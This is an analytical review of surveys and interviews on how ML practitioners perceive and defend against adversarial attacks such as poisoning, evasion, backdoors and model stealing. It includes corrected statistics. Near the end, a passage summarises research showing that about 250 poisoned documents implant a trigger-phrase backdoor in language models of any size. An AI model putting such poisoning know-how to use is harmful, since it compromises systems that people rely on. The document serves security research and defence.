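Nobody gave developers a reason to learn about attacks on models. Machine learning changes quickly, so participants studied whatever a project, a client or a degree required, which almost never included these attacks. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. One participant had taken privacy courses mainly to reassure large clients, but those clients were unlikely to ask about an attack they had never heard of. Participants who knew about attacks on models had often come across them by accident, for example in a podcast. Research papers were the main source of detail, but participants found them slow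 to read and hard to apply.

The exception was a data scientist at a defence contractor who saw such attacks "all the time". No other participant remembered being assigned a task that explicitly took these attacks into account, or had colleagues who called themselves experts in machine-learning security. Even this contractor's clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to persuade them that the threat was real.

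Another barrier was that developers could not assess the risk. They constantly tested their models for accuracy. One team leader offered colleagues a treat if they could find an input that broke a model, which resembles a security test. But such tests were usually meant to catch honest mistakes, such as a negative number where the model expected a positive one. They would probably miss the inputs a skilled attacker looks for, which seem normal but still produce the wrong answer. Only one participant had deliberately tested a model for weakness to attack.

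The third barrier was company structure. The banking manager had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two groups lived "in two different sets of worlds". Several other participants had no contact with security specialists. Nobody mentioned security staff taking part in the talks and events where developers learned from other teams. Security specialists, who knew how attackers behave, therefore had little chance to learn how the models worked, and the developers had nobody to correct their assumptions.

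This separation also left responsibility unclear. When the interviewers asked who should defend the model, participants suggested the security programmer, the IT department, the web developers and the owner of the company. Only one participant's employer had a team dedicated to the problem. Some developers acted without instructions, including one who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed right, while others kept to their assigned tasks.

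The other two studies support this part of the account. Four of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed passed responsibility for attacks on models to someone else, such as a client or another team. Boenisch and colleagues found companies of various sizes where nobody was responsible for securing the models. One respondent relied on Google and Amazon to store data and train models, and hoped the default settings offered enough protection. Kumar and colleagues had heard much the same from security analysts, who assumed that the makers of popular toolkits had already dealt with the problem.

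Developers who wanted to act faced further obstacles. Some projects left no time for security work. The defence contractor's data scientist estimated that the necessary specialists could cost millions of dollars a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and a participant who worked on government finance argued that a bank would not accept the lower accuracy because it would cost the bank money. None of the participants knew about the existing free tools for testing models against attack.

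### Lack of knowledge or lack of responsibility

Missing knowledge is the most convincing explanation where developers misjudged what an attacker needs. The data engineer with the API had considered evasion but rejected it for a mistaken reason. Assigning responsibility for security more clearly would not have corrected this, because a person in charge with the same belief would have protected the internal systems and left the API as it was. Mink and colleagues also saw several participants form misconceptions just after hearing a definition and examples, and abandon them only after a detailed discussion. Their employers and duties had not changed, so the discussion probably corrected the misconceptions. However, the researchers did not measure this systematically or check whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

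Missing knowledge is a much weaker explanation for the lack of defences. If nearly half of the 21 participants had not heard of attacks on models, at least 11 had, and at most one of those had a defence. Some knew very little, but knowing about the danger was clearly not enough. The defence contractor's case also suggests that the organisation matters, because its staff had a reason to learn and experts to ask. But this is a single case, and besides its structure, the company differed from the others in that it faced real attackers and its data scientist regularly read research papers.

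Some participants may also have had little to defend against. Several worked on internal forecasts, such as sales or a government's finances, that outsiders may never have been able to query. One respondent, whose comment became the title of Boenisch and colleagues' paper, had not thought about security, mainly because the systems were for research and not for a product. Of the 83 people in that survey, 48 used machine learning in academic research, although many also used it elsewhere. Leaving out a defence can be sensible in such cases if someone has checked who can reach the model.

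The two explanations are compatible if lack of knowledge causes the errors in developers' threat models and company structure allows those errors to last. The errors would last because nobody has the job of finding them and the people who could help work elsewhere. The evidence for errors is more direct, since researchers could compare what a participant said with how the attack works. The evidence about company structure consists mostly of participants' own explanations, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that the company provides no time than to admit a lack of interest. Mink and colleagues also set out to find barriers, so they asked questions that encouraged such answers.

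None of the studies can show which explanation matters more. That would require comparing similar teams, some given training and others given a named person responsible for the model's security. Boenisch and colleagues' finding that company size had no significant effect is a poor substitute for this comparison, because a large company can leave responsibility as vague as a small one.

### Who took part, and what they were building

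The samples are small and unusual. Bieringer and colleagues approached two companies with more than 140,000 employees each, and both refused after assessing the risk of taking part. Seven of the 15 people they interviewed came from three companies, so their answers may partly reflect what colleagues had told each other.

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, and they acknowledge that people on the site may not represent all practitioners. A freelancer hired for one project may never meet the company's security staff or learn who is responsible for what, so the interviews could overstate the separation between teams, at least for permanent employees. Boenisch and colleagues' survey probably overstates practitioners' security knowledge, because they offered no payment and people already interested in security were more likely to take part.

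The studies also predate most products built on large language models. Participants worked on tasks such as sales forecasting, image recognition and product recommendation. Recent papers still rely on their answers. For example, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites Boenisch and colleagues when it describes practitioners' awareness as generally low, although the survey dates from 2020. Developers now often build on a model that another company trained, and may have no access to its training data. Their product may also be an agent that acts on a user's behalf. The belief that an attacker must first break in would be especially misleading for prompt injection, which requires no break-in.

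*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found some of the older habits still present among people who build software on existing models. The study covered failures in general, including harmless errors as well as attacks. One developer's team tested a language model by asking it random questions and checking whether the answers were safe. Another consulted the legal or compliance team and stopped if they objected. Random questions are unlikely to include the one an attacker would choose, and a compliance team may not know that such a question exists.

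## Surveys of whether security knowledge raises concern about attacks

The interviews with developers had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether people who know more about attacks also worry more about them. Two surveys compared people with different backgrounds. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Why do so?* and found that those who had studied attacks on models rated the attacks as more relevant to their work. This result is credible, though the effect is modest. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and concluded that a background in security raises concern while a background in machine learning does not, but this conclusion depends on a statistical mistake.

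### How the larger survey worked

*Why do so?* is an early version of *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, which Grosse and colleagues published in an IEEE journal in 2023. The researchers first recruited from their own contacts, then joined online communities for machine-learning practitioners and sent members direct messages. They did not pay participants. They had calculated that they needed up to 97 people to detect a medium-sized effect, and they stopped at 139 usable replies. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their field. The sample therefore probably underrepresents the people who would have been least concerned. It may also include up to 35 academics with no experience in industry.

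After the open question about their most pressing security challenges, respondents said whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, how likely they thought an attack was in the next 12 months, and which protective measures their organisation had in place. They then read descriptions of five real attacks (poisoning, evasion, backdoors, membership inference and model stealing) and the made-up one. For each attack, they chose one of the four relevance ratings, "I don't know" or "I don't understand threat scenario", and gave a reason for their answer.

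The made-up attack worked as a check, scoring 0.26 on average against 1.71 to 2.37 for the real ones. The ranking of the real attacks is less reliable because everyone saw them in the same order, and the average scores never rise from one attack to the next: 2.37 for poisoning, 1.99 for evasion, 1.76 for backdoors, and 1.71 for both membership inference and model stealing. Grosse and colleagues suspect that respondents were getting tired. Poisoning also came first in Microsoft's 2020 interviews, so the concern about it may be real, but this survey is weak confirmation.

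### What counted as knowledge

The questionnaire measured knowledge by asking respondents in which areas they had "taken a lecture or intense course". By that definition 114 people knew machine learning, 48 knew security and 40 knew attacks on models. Asking about courses is more factual than asking people to rate their own expertise, so it left respondents less room to exaggerate. But it counts a self-taught specialist as lacking knowledge and someone who attended one lecture years ago as having it. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* used a stricter check. It asked participants to rate their familiarity with a list of attacks that included two obscure terms, which would expose anyone who claimed to know everything.

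Grosse and colleagues do not report whether the 48 people who had taken a security course were more concerned about attacks on models than the other respondents. They collected the answers needed for this comparison, but it appears in neither their summary of tests nor the detailed appendix. The largest survey on the subject therefore does not show whether ordinary security knowledge raises concern about these attacks.

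The three kinds of knowledge also overlapped. Of the 40 people who had studied attacks on models, about 25 had also studied security, compared with about 23 of the other 99. Nearly all of the 40 had studied machine learning too. Grosse and colleagues analysed each kind of knowledge separately, so a difference that appears to come from studying attacks could come partly from security training.

### Who was more concerned

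The table shows three of the comparisons. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the first group gave the higher rating, calculated from the Mann–Whitney counts in the paper's appendix, so 50% means no difference. The p-values are taken directly from the appendix.

| Attack | Studied attacks on models (40) v. not (99) | Studied machine learning (114) v. not (25) | Works at an IT-security company (15) v. elsewhere (124) |
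|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 64% (p = 0.01) | 61% (p = 0.07) | 65% (p = 0.06) |
| Evasion | 65% (p < 0.01) | 64% (p = 0.03) | 68% (p = 0.02) |
| Backdoor | 65% (p = 0.01) | 59% (p = 0.15) | 74% (p = 0.002) |
| Membership inference | 65% (p < 0.01) | 64% (p = 0.03) | 67% (p = 0.03) |
| Model stealing | 62% (p = 0.02) | 62% (p = 0.05) | 56% (p = 0.42) |
| Made-up attack | 55% (p = 0.33) | 52% (p = 0.76) | 51% (p = 0.88) |

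People who had taken a course on attacks on models were more concerned about all five real attacks than people who hadn't. The effect is modest. When one person from each group is paired, the person who hadn't taken the course is the more concerned in roughly a third of pairs. Those who had taken it did not rate the made-up attack significantly higher, which suggests that they weren't alarmed by everything.

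Grosse and colleagues conclude that knowledge of machine learning mattered only for evasion and membership inference. That is correct if the threshold is a p-value below 0.05, but the percentages in the second column are nearly as high as those in the first. Only 25 people had not studied machine learning, and a difference of the same size is harder to confirm with so small a group. The text also gives p-values above 0.5 for the other attacks, while the appendix gives 0.05 to 0.15 for the real ones, so the text probably contains a misprint. The survey does not show that studying attacks matters much more than studying machine learning.

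The 15 people at IT-security companies were more worried about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. Working at such a company is the survey's closest measure of ordinary security expertise, but it is a weak one, because an employer's business differs from an employee's knowledge. A company that sells malware detection has opponents who try to fool its models every day. One respondent who used AI for security called tampered training data "one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system". Even an accountant at such a company, with no security training, might reasonably rate the attacks highly.

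Technical and non-technical staff did not differ significantly in how they rated any real attack (p = 0.39 or higher). The paper reports 48 people in the technical group and 91 in the non-technical group, but about 90 of the 139 were machine-learning engineers, machine-learning researchers or data scientists, so the labels may be swapped. If so, the result for real attacks would still hold, but the one difference that did appear would be reversed. The group labelled technical rated the made-up attack higher (p = 0.05).

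Having already suffered a circumvention did not predict concern about any attack, but people who expected to become victims in the coming year were more concerned about poisoning and evasion.

### "I don't know" as a low rating

A problem with these comparisons is that the scores behind them must include values outside the four-point scale. On such a scale, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average) cannot go much above 1.5, its value when half the respondents choose each end. For the 25 people who had not studied machine learning, it was between 1.9 and 2.04 on the real attacks. Grosse and colleagues mention that they gave a code to replies without a rating, and the very low average for the made-up attack implies that this code was lower than the one for "irrelevant".

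Someone who ticked "I don't know" would then count as less concerned than someone who had understood the attack and dismissed it. People who have taken a course on attacks are less likely to tick that box, so part of the gap in the first column may reflect whether respondents could follow the description. The made-up attack can't rule this out because it was new to everybody. Repeating the tests without the unrated replies would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper does not include that analysis.

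Two other results fit this explanation. The 40 people who had studied attacks on models did not rate their own risk of attack in the next 12 months significantly higher than everyone else did (p = 0.25 in the appendix), and they reported nearly the same number of past circumventions. They differed in how they judged a specific attack presented to them, which is narrower than a difference in general worry.

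### AI maturity and protective measures

Grosse and colleagues also counted how many protective measures each organisation had, from zero to seven. They used ordinal regression, which estimates how each factor relates to an ordered outcome while holding the others constant. AI maturity (p = 0.004), past circumventions (p = 0.012) and expected risk (p = 0.013) each predicted a higher count. Organisation size did not predict the count (p = 0.87).

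The options included documentation, guidelines, fail-safe plans, incident response, security testing and having a human in the loop. Most of these are good practice for any software, and several, such as incident response, only make sense once a model is running, which rules out teams still evaluating use cases. Maturity and measures could therefore be linked even if mature organisations thought about attackers no more than others did. The maturity question was also about the respondent's own projects, so a new team in an experienced company would look immature.

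The test of maturity against concern is the relevant one for whether maturity changes which threats people consider. The paper's summary of tests marks that relationship as not significant but gives no figures.

People who had studied attacks on models also reported more measures, an average of 3.45 compared with 2.72 for others. The p-value for this difference is 0.0024 in the main text but 0.05 in the appendix. Recalculating it from the appendix's count also gives about 0.05, so the evidence is much weaker than the main text suggests.

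AI maturity did not predict whether an organisation had suffered a circumvention (p = 0.19), but "circumvention" covered many kinds of incident. Of the 24 people who reported one, only five described a recognisable attack on a model (three cases of evasion and two of poisoning). Six described data breaches, four described other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify. A real link between maturity and attacks on models would be hard to detect in these data.

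One of the poisoning cases involved insiders, without any outsider gaining access. A respondent reported that a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

### Why people called an attack relevant or irrelevant

Two researchers sorted the written reasons into categories and counted only the labels they agreed on. Their agreement was moderate for some attacks, so small differences between the counts mean little. The early version of the paper leaves out the reasons for backdoors because they resembled those for poisoning.

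| Attack | Common reasons for calling it relevant | Common reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Matters in the respondent's application (10); harms the model's performance (9) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14); doesn't apply to this use (9); nobody would try (8) |
| Evasion | Harms the model's performance (11); a safety problem more than a security one (6) | Attackers can't reach the input data (11); doesn't apply to this use (10); nobody would try (7) |
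| Membership inference | Would amount to a data breach (21) | Doesn't apply to this use (10); the data are not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | Loss of intellectual property (8); general harm to the business (5); profit for a competitor (5) | Doesn't apply to this use (13); outsiders can't query the model (7) |

Respondents who disagreed about an attack were often answering different questions, with some judging how much damage it could do and others whether an attacker could get the access it required. More security training would not necessarily resolve the disagreement, because someone who knows exactly how poisoning works can still correctly say that nobody outside the company can access the training data. One respondent's training data, for example, came from clinical studies that the company ran itself.

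Other dismissals look like mistakes. One respondent dismissed evasion because the company had multi-factor login, role-based access controls and encryption, confusing evasion with a break-in, as also happened in the developer interviews. Another, who worked with news, thought membership inference was unlikely because the models handled new stories and had been trained on old ones, but the attack targets the training data, which in this case was the old stories. Security training would probably help in these cases.

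### Attacks and ordinary failures

Some respondents did not distinguish attacks from accidents. Two of the three reports of evasion concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. Another respondent described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one family of malware dominated the training data because of a badly configured filter and made the new model worse than the old one. Asked about evasion, one person wrote that it might be a case of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones.

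The distinction may not matter much to the person repairing the model, because checking the training data for odd patterns would catch both the bad filter and a clumsy saboteur. It matters for a threat model because attackers adapt. A filter's mistakes stay the same after a check is added, whereas a saboteur who learns of the check will look for a way round it. One respondent had seen users adapt in this way, trying out different comments to find out what triggered the company's spam and abuse detection and telling each other how to get past it. The respondent mentioned this under membership inference, though it is much closer to evasion.

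This also affects the ratings, because a respondent who calls evasion "very relevant" on the grounds that wrong answers are bad for business may not have an attacker in mind. Grosse and colleagues compare their finding with a 1992 study in which managers introducing information systems ranked deliberate outside attacks below system failure. They leave open whether attacks and failures need to be distinguished in practice.

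### Twelve professionals and six tests

Kakkad and colleagues recruited participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. Twenty-four people enquired and 12 took part, each receiving $5 for a ten-minute survey. The researchers examined whether respondents' work experience and education in security, machine learning and privacy were linked to their concern about attacks. They reported a link for security work, security education and privacy education, but not for privacy work, machine learning work or machine learning education. The paper's text and summary table agree on these results.

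The columns in the appendix run from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", which matches a question about how relevant security is to machine learning, not how concerned respondents were about attacks. The question number in the paper belongs to a different item, about whether machine learning is essential today. Four people answered "extremely relevant", seven "moderately relevant" and one "relevant" without any interdependence between the fields.

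Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. The test holds the totals fixed and calculates how likely each possible set of answers would be if background made no difference. The p-value is the combined probability of the observed result and all results that are equally or less likely, but they used the probability of the observed result alone.

For security education, the paper reports 0.035, which is the probability of the observed pattern alone. Seven of the 12 people had security education, and there are 792 ways to choose seven people from 12. The answers fall in the observed pattern in 28 of these, which gives 28/792, or 0.035. The p-value also includes less likely patterns, which account for another 29 ways. It is therefore 57/792, or 0.072, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

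| Background | Figure in the paper | Probability of the exact result, recalculated | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Machine-learning work | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Privacy work | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the six results is statistically significant. The shortcut fails because there are so many possible results that each one is improbable. In the row for machine-learning work, for example, the observed result had a probability of only 0.101, yet it was the most likely one. Three of the published figures also contain arithmetic errors. With these corrected, even the researchers' own method would reverse their findings on privacy, showing a link with work experience and none with education.

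The answers also don't support their conclusion that security training raises concern and machine-learning training doesn't. Only one of the seven people with security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without it. Three of the four people with machine-learning education gave that answer, compared with one of the eight without it. These groups are too small to support a general theory.

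A sample this small could hardly have shown the expected effect. Even if all four "extremely relevant" answers had come from the seven people with security education, the most favourable outcome possible, that result would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Running six tests also raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 26%, if the tests are independent.

The respondents' ratings of each STRIDE category are a much better measure of concern, but the researchers did not compare these ratings by background. Respondents rated information disclosure and tampering highest, and denial of service and elevation of privilege lowest.

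### Many tests and few corrections

Grosse and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests in the 2022 survey either. They made at least 35 comparisons between a characteristic of the respondents and concern about a real attack. If none of these relationships existed, one or two would be significant by chance. They found 14 significant relationships, far more than that, although ratings by the same people tend to be correlated, so the results are not independent evidence.

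The consistent pattern across the five attacks is better evidence than any single p-value, and it is best read as one moderately supported finding. The individual results are weaker after correcting for multiple comparisons. Dividing 0.05 by the five attacks gives a threshold of 0.01. At that threshold, the effect of studying attacks holds for evasion and membership inference, is borderline for poisoning and backdoors, and fails for model stealing. Dividing by all 35 comparisons gives a threshold of about 0.0014, which none of the knowledge results meets. The only result that meets it is that the 20 women in the sample were less concerned about backdoors than the men (p = 0.0006). The researchers had predicted that women would be similarly or more concerned, and the only explanation they suggested was that the women worked on different applications.

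Security research has a poor record with this kind of evidence. Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, examined 431 statistical tests from studies published between 2006 and 2016. Many of the studies were too small to reliably detect the effects being tested, and their results were especially likely to lose statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. Groß (2021), in *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False*, then estimated that, under one set of assumptions, 48 of the 142 significant results were true, or about a third.

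A simple calculation shows how the share of true findings can be so low. Suppose researchers test 100 relationships, of which 20 are real, and detect half of the real ones. At the 0.05 threshold, they also get four false positives from the other 80, so 10 of their 14 findings are true. If choices in design, analysis or reporting then turn 30% of the negative results into positive ones, they add three true findings and about 23 false ones, leaving 13 true findings out of about 40.

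The answer depends heavily on those starting assumptions. A link between studying attacks and rating them as relevant was more plausible in advance than a one-in-five guess implies, and Grosse and colleagues set out to test it. Less expected findings, such as the one about women and backdoors, deserve more scepticism.

### Which causes which

Even if the link is real, a survey taken at one moment can't show that knowledge caused the concern. Grosse and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since people who are worried about attacks have a reason to take a course on them. Someone's job could also produce both the knowledge and the concern. For example, an engineer who works on fraud detection may be sent on the course and also have good reason to worry about attacks.

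Evidence from related subjects is mixed. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of ordinary security risks, reports that more experienced and specialised professionals tended to give higher risk ratings. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared academic AI experts with the general public and found that the experts saw less risk in AI as a whole, with an average risk score of 19.3% against the public's 34.7%, and more benefit. Neither study asked about attacks on models, but together they suggest that expertise doesn't consistently raise or lower concern across subjects.

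People may also overestimate the security of their own systems. In early results from *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022), 143 developers and students estimated how many web applications suffer from five common security flaws, first for other people's work and later for their own. They considered themselves better than average at avoiding the flaws. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether each attack was relevant in their own work, so the same optimism could lower the ratings, and a course that corrected this optimism might raise them.

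The most direct test of whether security knowledge raises concern would be to teach some practitioners about attacks, leave a similar group untaught, and compare the two groups' ratings before and after. Kakkad and colleagues did part of this in a second study with 15 students. The students answered questions, spent up to 15 minutes on each of two hacking puzzles involving machine learning, and answered the questions again. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The study had no untaught group, and its recruiting posters had asked for security enthusiasts. Twelve students solved the first puzzle, which involved training a model normally, but none solved the second, which required them to poison one.

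## A survey of 271 practitioners on what attackers can reach

Many people in the 2022 survey dismissed an attack because outsiders couldn't reach the data or the model, but the survey could not show how common such closed systems were. In their 2023 study, presented at USENIX Security in 2024, Grosse and colleagues therefore asked 271 practitioners what third parties could access. Outsiders could often query a model but could rarely reach its training data or parameters. Respondents' security knowledge had no detectable link with any kind of access.

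### How the survey measured access

The survey ran from 21 April to 6 July 2023. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to anyone who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, because they wanted people who handle models or data directly. Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered every question. About half had models in production. Roughly a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. Respondents with several AI projects had to pick one, "for example your favorite", and answer about that project.

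Respondents classified the training data and the model's parameters each as "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". They also estimated how many of the model's outputs a third party could observe and how many queries a third party could make while the model was available.

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the requirements of six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference. In attribute inference, an attacker uses the model's parameters to work out sensitive properties of the training data. They counted a system as open to an attack if third parties had everything the attack requires. This procedure shows whether an outsider could attempt an attack, but not whether it would succeed or be worth the effort.

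Two details of the questionnaire make the results harder to interpret. The researchers apparently counted "under access control" as no access, since the published results mostly distinguish only access from no access. They also grouped clients with employees as people inside the company, so a dishonest customer with an account, or someone who had stolen an employee's password, may not count as an outsider.

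The other problem is that the lowest printed answer to the question about queries is "<10", with no option for none, but Grosse and colleagues report that 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries. They do not explain the discrepancy. The online form may have had an extra option, or they may have inferred the figure from other answers.

### Open models and closed data

The most common arrangement was to let outsiders query the model and see its outputs.

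| What third parties could reach | Share of the 271 respondents |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the model's parameters | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | 3.4% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

These percentages include people who skipped a question, so they understate how common each arrangement was. Among the 203 who answered all four questions, about 44% allowed queries and showed the outputs, and about a third allowed no access.

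The "queries only" label is probably wrong. Adding up every group that allowed queries gives 46.4%, but elsewhere in the paper only 39.5% of respondents said that outsiders could query their model. If the 7.4% under this label could see outputs without submitting queries, the total falls to 39.0%, which is close to that figure. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, the slides for their conference talk, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) also describe output without input as common. The label matters because an attacker who can submit inputs but sees no outputs has to prepare an attack on another model and hope that it transfers, while one who sees only outputs can't probe the model and has to learn from its answers to other people.

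| Attack | What outsiders need | Share of systems that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full access to the model | Parameters and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model | Queries | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Queries and outputs of a model that is not already public | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
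| Attribute inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

The smallest figures are based on about 13 respondents who described systems open to backdoors and about 11 who described systems open to evasion with full access to the model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice, but that attackers' limited access may help explain why companies have reported few incidents.

### Public data and the attackers in research papers

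Keeping a training set private doesn't prevent poisoning if the data came from somewhere public. Of the roughly 194 respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources such as the internet, where an attacker could alter it before the company collected it. That 42% makes up about 30% of the whole sample, compared with the 6.6% who gave outsiders direct access to their training data.

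Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned a third-party model, training it further on their own data. Such a model could already contain a backdoor. The 4.7% figure for backdoors includes neither of these routes, so it is not an estimate of how many systems are vulnerable.

Grosse and colleagues used existing reviews to compare the survey answers with the attackers that researchers usually assume. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents took between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources. Most took either less or much more.

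Part of this mismatch may come from the questionnaire. Its options jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so someone who took 20% of their data from public sources had no correct option. The researchers acknowledge that their options did not match the ranges in the papers and that they had to estimate. The public share is also only an upper limit on what an attacker could change, since nobody controls every website a company collects data from.

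For large language models, later research suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The number also mattered more than the percentage when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data.

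If this holds more widely, a company that takes 2% of a large training set from the internet is not much safer than one that takes 40%, because either share could hold 250 documents. But Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's filters. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. Most of Grosse and colleagues' respondents did not train large language models. More than half worked with inputs of only 10 to 1,000 features, such as the amount and time of a payment, and the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may follow a different pattern for models with such inputs.

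### How many queries an attacker gets

The comparison of query numbers has a similar weakness. Respondents tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most research attacks needed an amount in between.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Evasion papers that needed this many | Model-stealing papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
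| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

Eight of the 11 evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, so the relevant figure is the share of systems that allow at least 1,000, which is 7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6 = 24.1%. Counting only the 4.8% of respondents who reported 100 to 1,000 queries makes the research look badly out of step with practice. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries would raise the share only from 24.1% to 28.9%, while an attack that needed just a handful could reach up to 44.4%. Grosse and colleagues make the same calculation and recommend that researchers aim for fewer than 100 queries.

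The limits are rough because respondents only had to give educated guesses, and the questionnaire did not specify whether a limit applied to one account or to all outsiders together. If it applied to one account, an attacker who can open 50 accounts has 50 times that limit.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. The survey's findings on access support this, but researchers have good reason to assume a strong attacker. A defence that holds against someone who knows the whole model should also hold against someone who knows less, while success against a weak attacker is little evidence that it would hold against a strong one. The survey is more useful for deciding which attacks a company should prepare for first than for deciding which ones researchers should stop studying.

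### What went with access

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether the background of respondents and their companies could explain how exposed their systems were. They used seven factors:

- AI knowledge, security knowledge and AI-security knowledge, each measured in years of work;
- AI maturity, measured by the status of the respondent's projects;
- the size of the company;
- the size of the team;
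- whether the team worked with a domain expert, such as a doctor on a medical project.

They calculated the rank correlation of each factor with eight properties of the system. Four of these were third parties' access to the training data, the model, queries and outputs. The other four were the share of training data from public sources, the share of test data from public sources, the use of third-party models and the use of a domain expert. With 56 combinations, the Bonferroni correction gives a significance threshold of about 0.0009. One combination pairs the use of a domain expert with itself, so there were only 55 real tests, but this barely changes the threshold.

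Security knowledge, AI-security knowledge, company size and team size did not correlate significantly with any of the eight properties. Only four results were significant, and all linked AI knowledge or AI maturity with using less public data.

| Factor | Public share of | Rank correlation | Correlation squared | p-value in the paper | p-value recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI maturity | Training data | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 |
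| AI maturity | Test data | −0.34 | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 |
| AI knowledge | Training data | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| AI knowledge | Test data | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is about 12% for the strongest result and 5% or 6% for each of the other three, so a company's AI maturity is a very weak predictor of how much public data it uses.

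The two p-values for AI maturity can't both be right as printed. With similar numbers of answers, a stronger correlation should have a smaller p-value, but the p-value printed for −0.24 is smaller than the one for −0.34. A standard approximation converts a correlation r into a score, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3), where n is the number of answers, and a larger score means a smaller p-value. The results for AI knowledge imply that about 208 people answered. With 208 answers, a correlation of −0.24 gives a score of 0.245 × 14.3 = 3.5 (ignoring the sign) and a p-value of about 0.0005, which is the value printed beside −0.34. The p-value printed beside −0.24 would require more than 400 answers, but the survey had only 271 respondents.

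Either the two p-values or the two correlations are swapped. Both results are significant either way, but readers can't tell whether AI maturity correlates more strongly with training data or with test data.

The four results also overlap, because experienced people often work at companies with established AI projects, and a team that collects its own training data probably collects its own test data too. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether AI knowledge still mattered after accounting for AI maturity.

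They write that maturity "affected" the use of public data, but a correlation can't establish that, and this one could have a cause unrelated to attackers. A team evaluating a possible use of AI may start with a free public dataset because it has nothing else, whereas a product that has been running for five years has plenty of data from its customers. Relying less on public sources would still make poisoning harder, even if nobody at the company had considered that risk.

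### How large an effect the survey could find

With about 200 answers, a true correlation has to be about 0.29 to pass the significance threshold of 0.0009 four times in five. Passing requires an observed z-score of about 3.32. Chance moves the observed score above or below its true value, so to pass that often, the true score has to be about 0.84 higher, or 4.16. Dividing 4.16 by √197 gives 0.296, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29.

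| True correlation | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.20 | 32% |
| 0.23 | 49% |
| 0.29 | 80% |

If security knowledge had a correlation of 0.2 with some kind of access, this survey would miss it about two times in three. In the 2022 survey, the link between studying attacks and concern about evasion was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24, and the test used here would miss an effect of that size about half the time. Three of the four significant results only just pass the strict threshold, and such results tend to overstate the real relationship.

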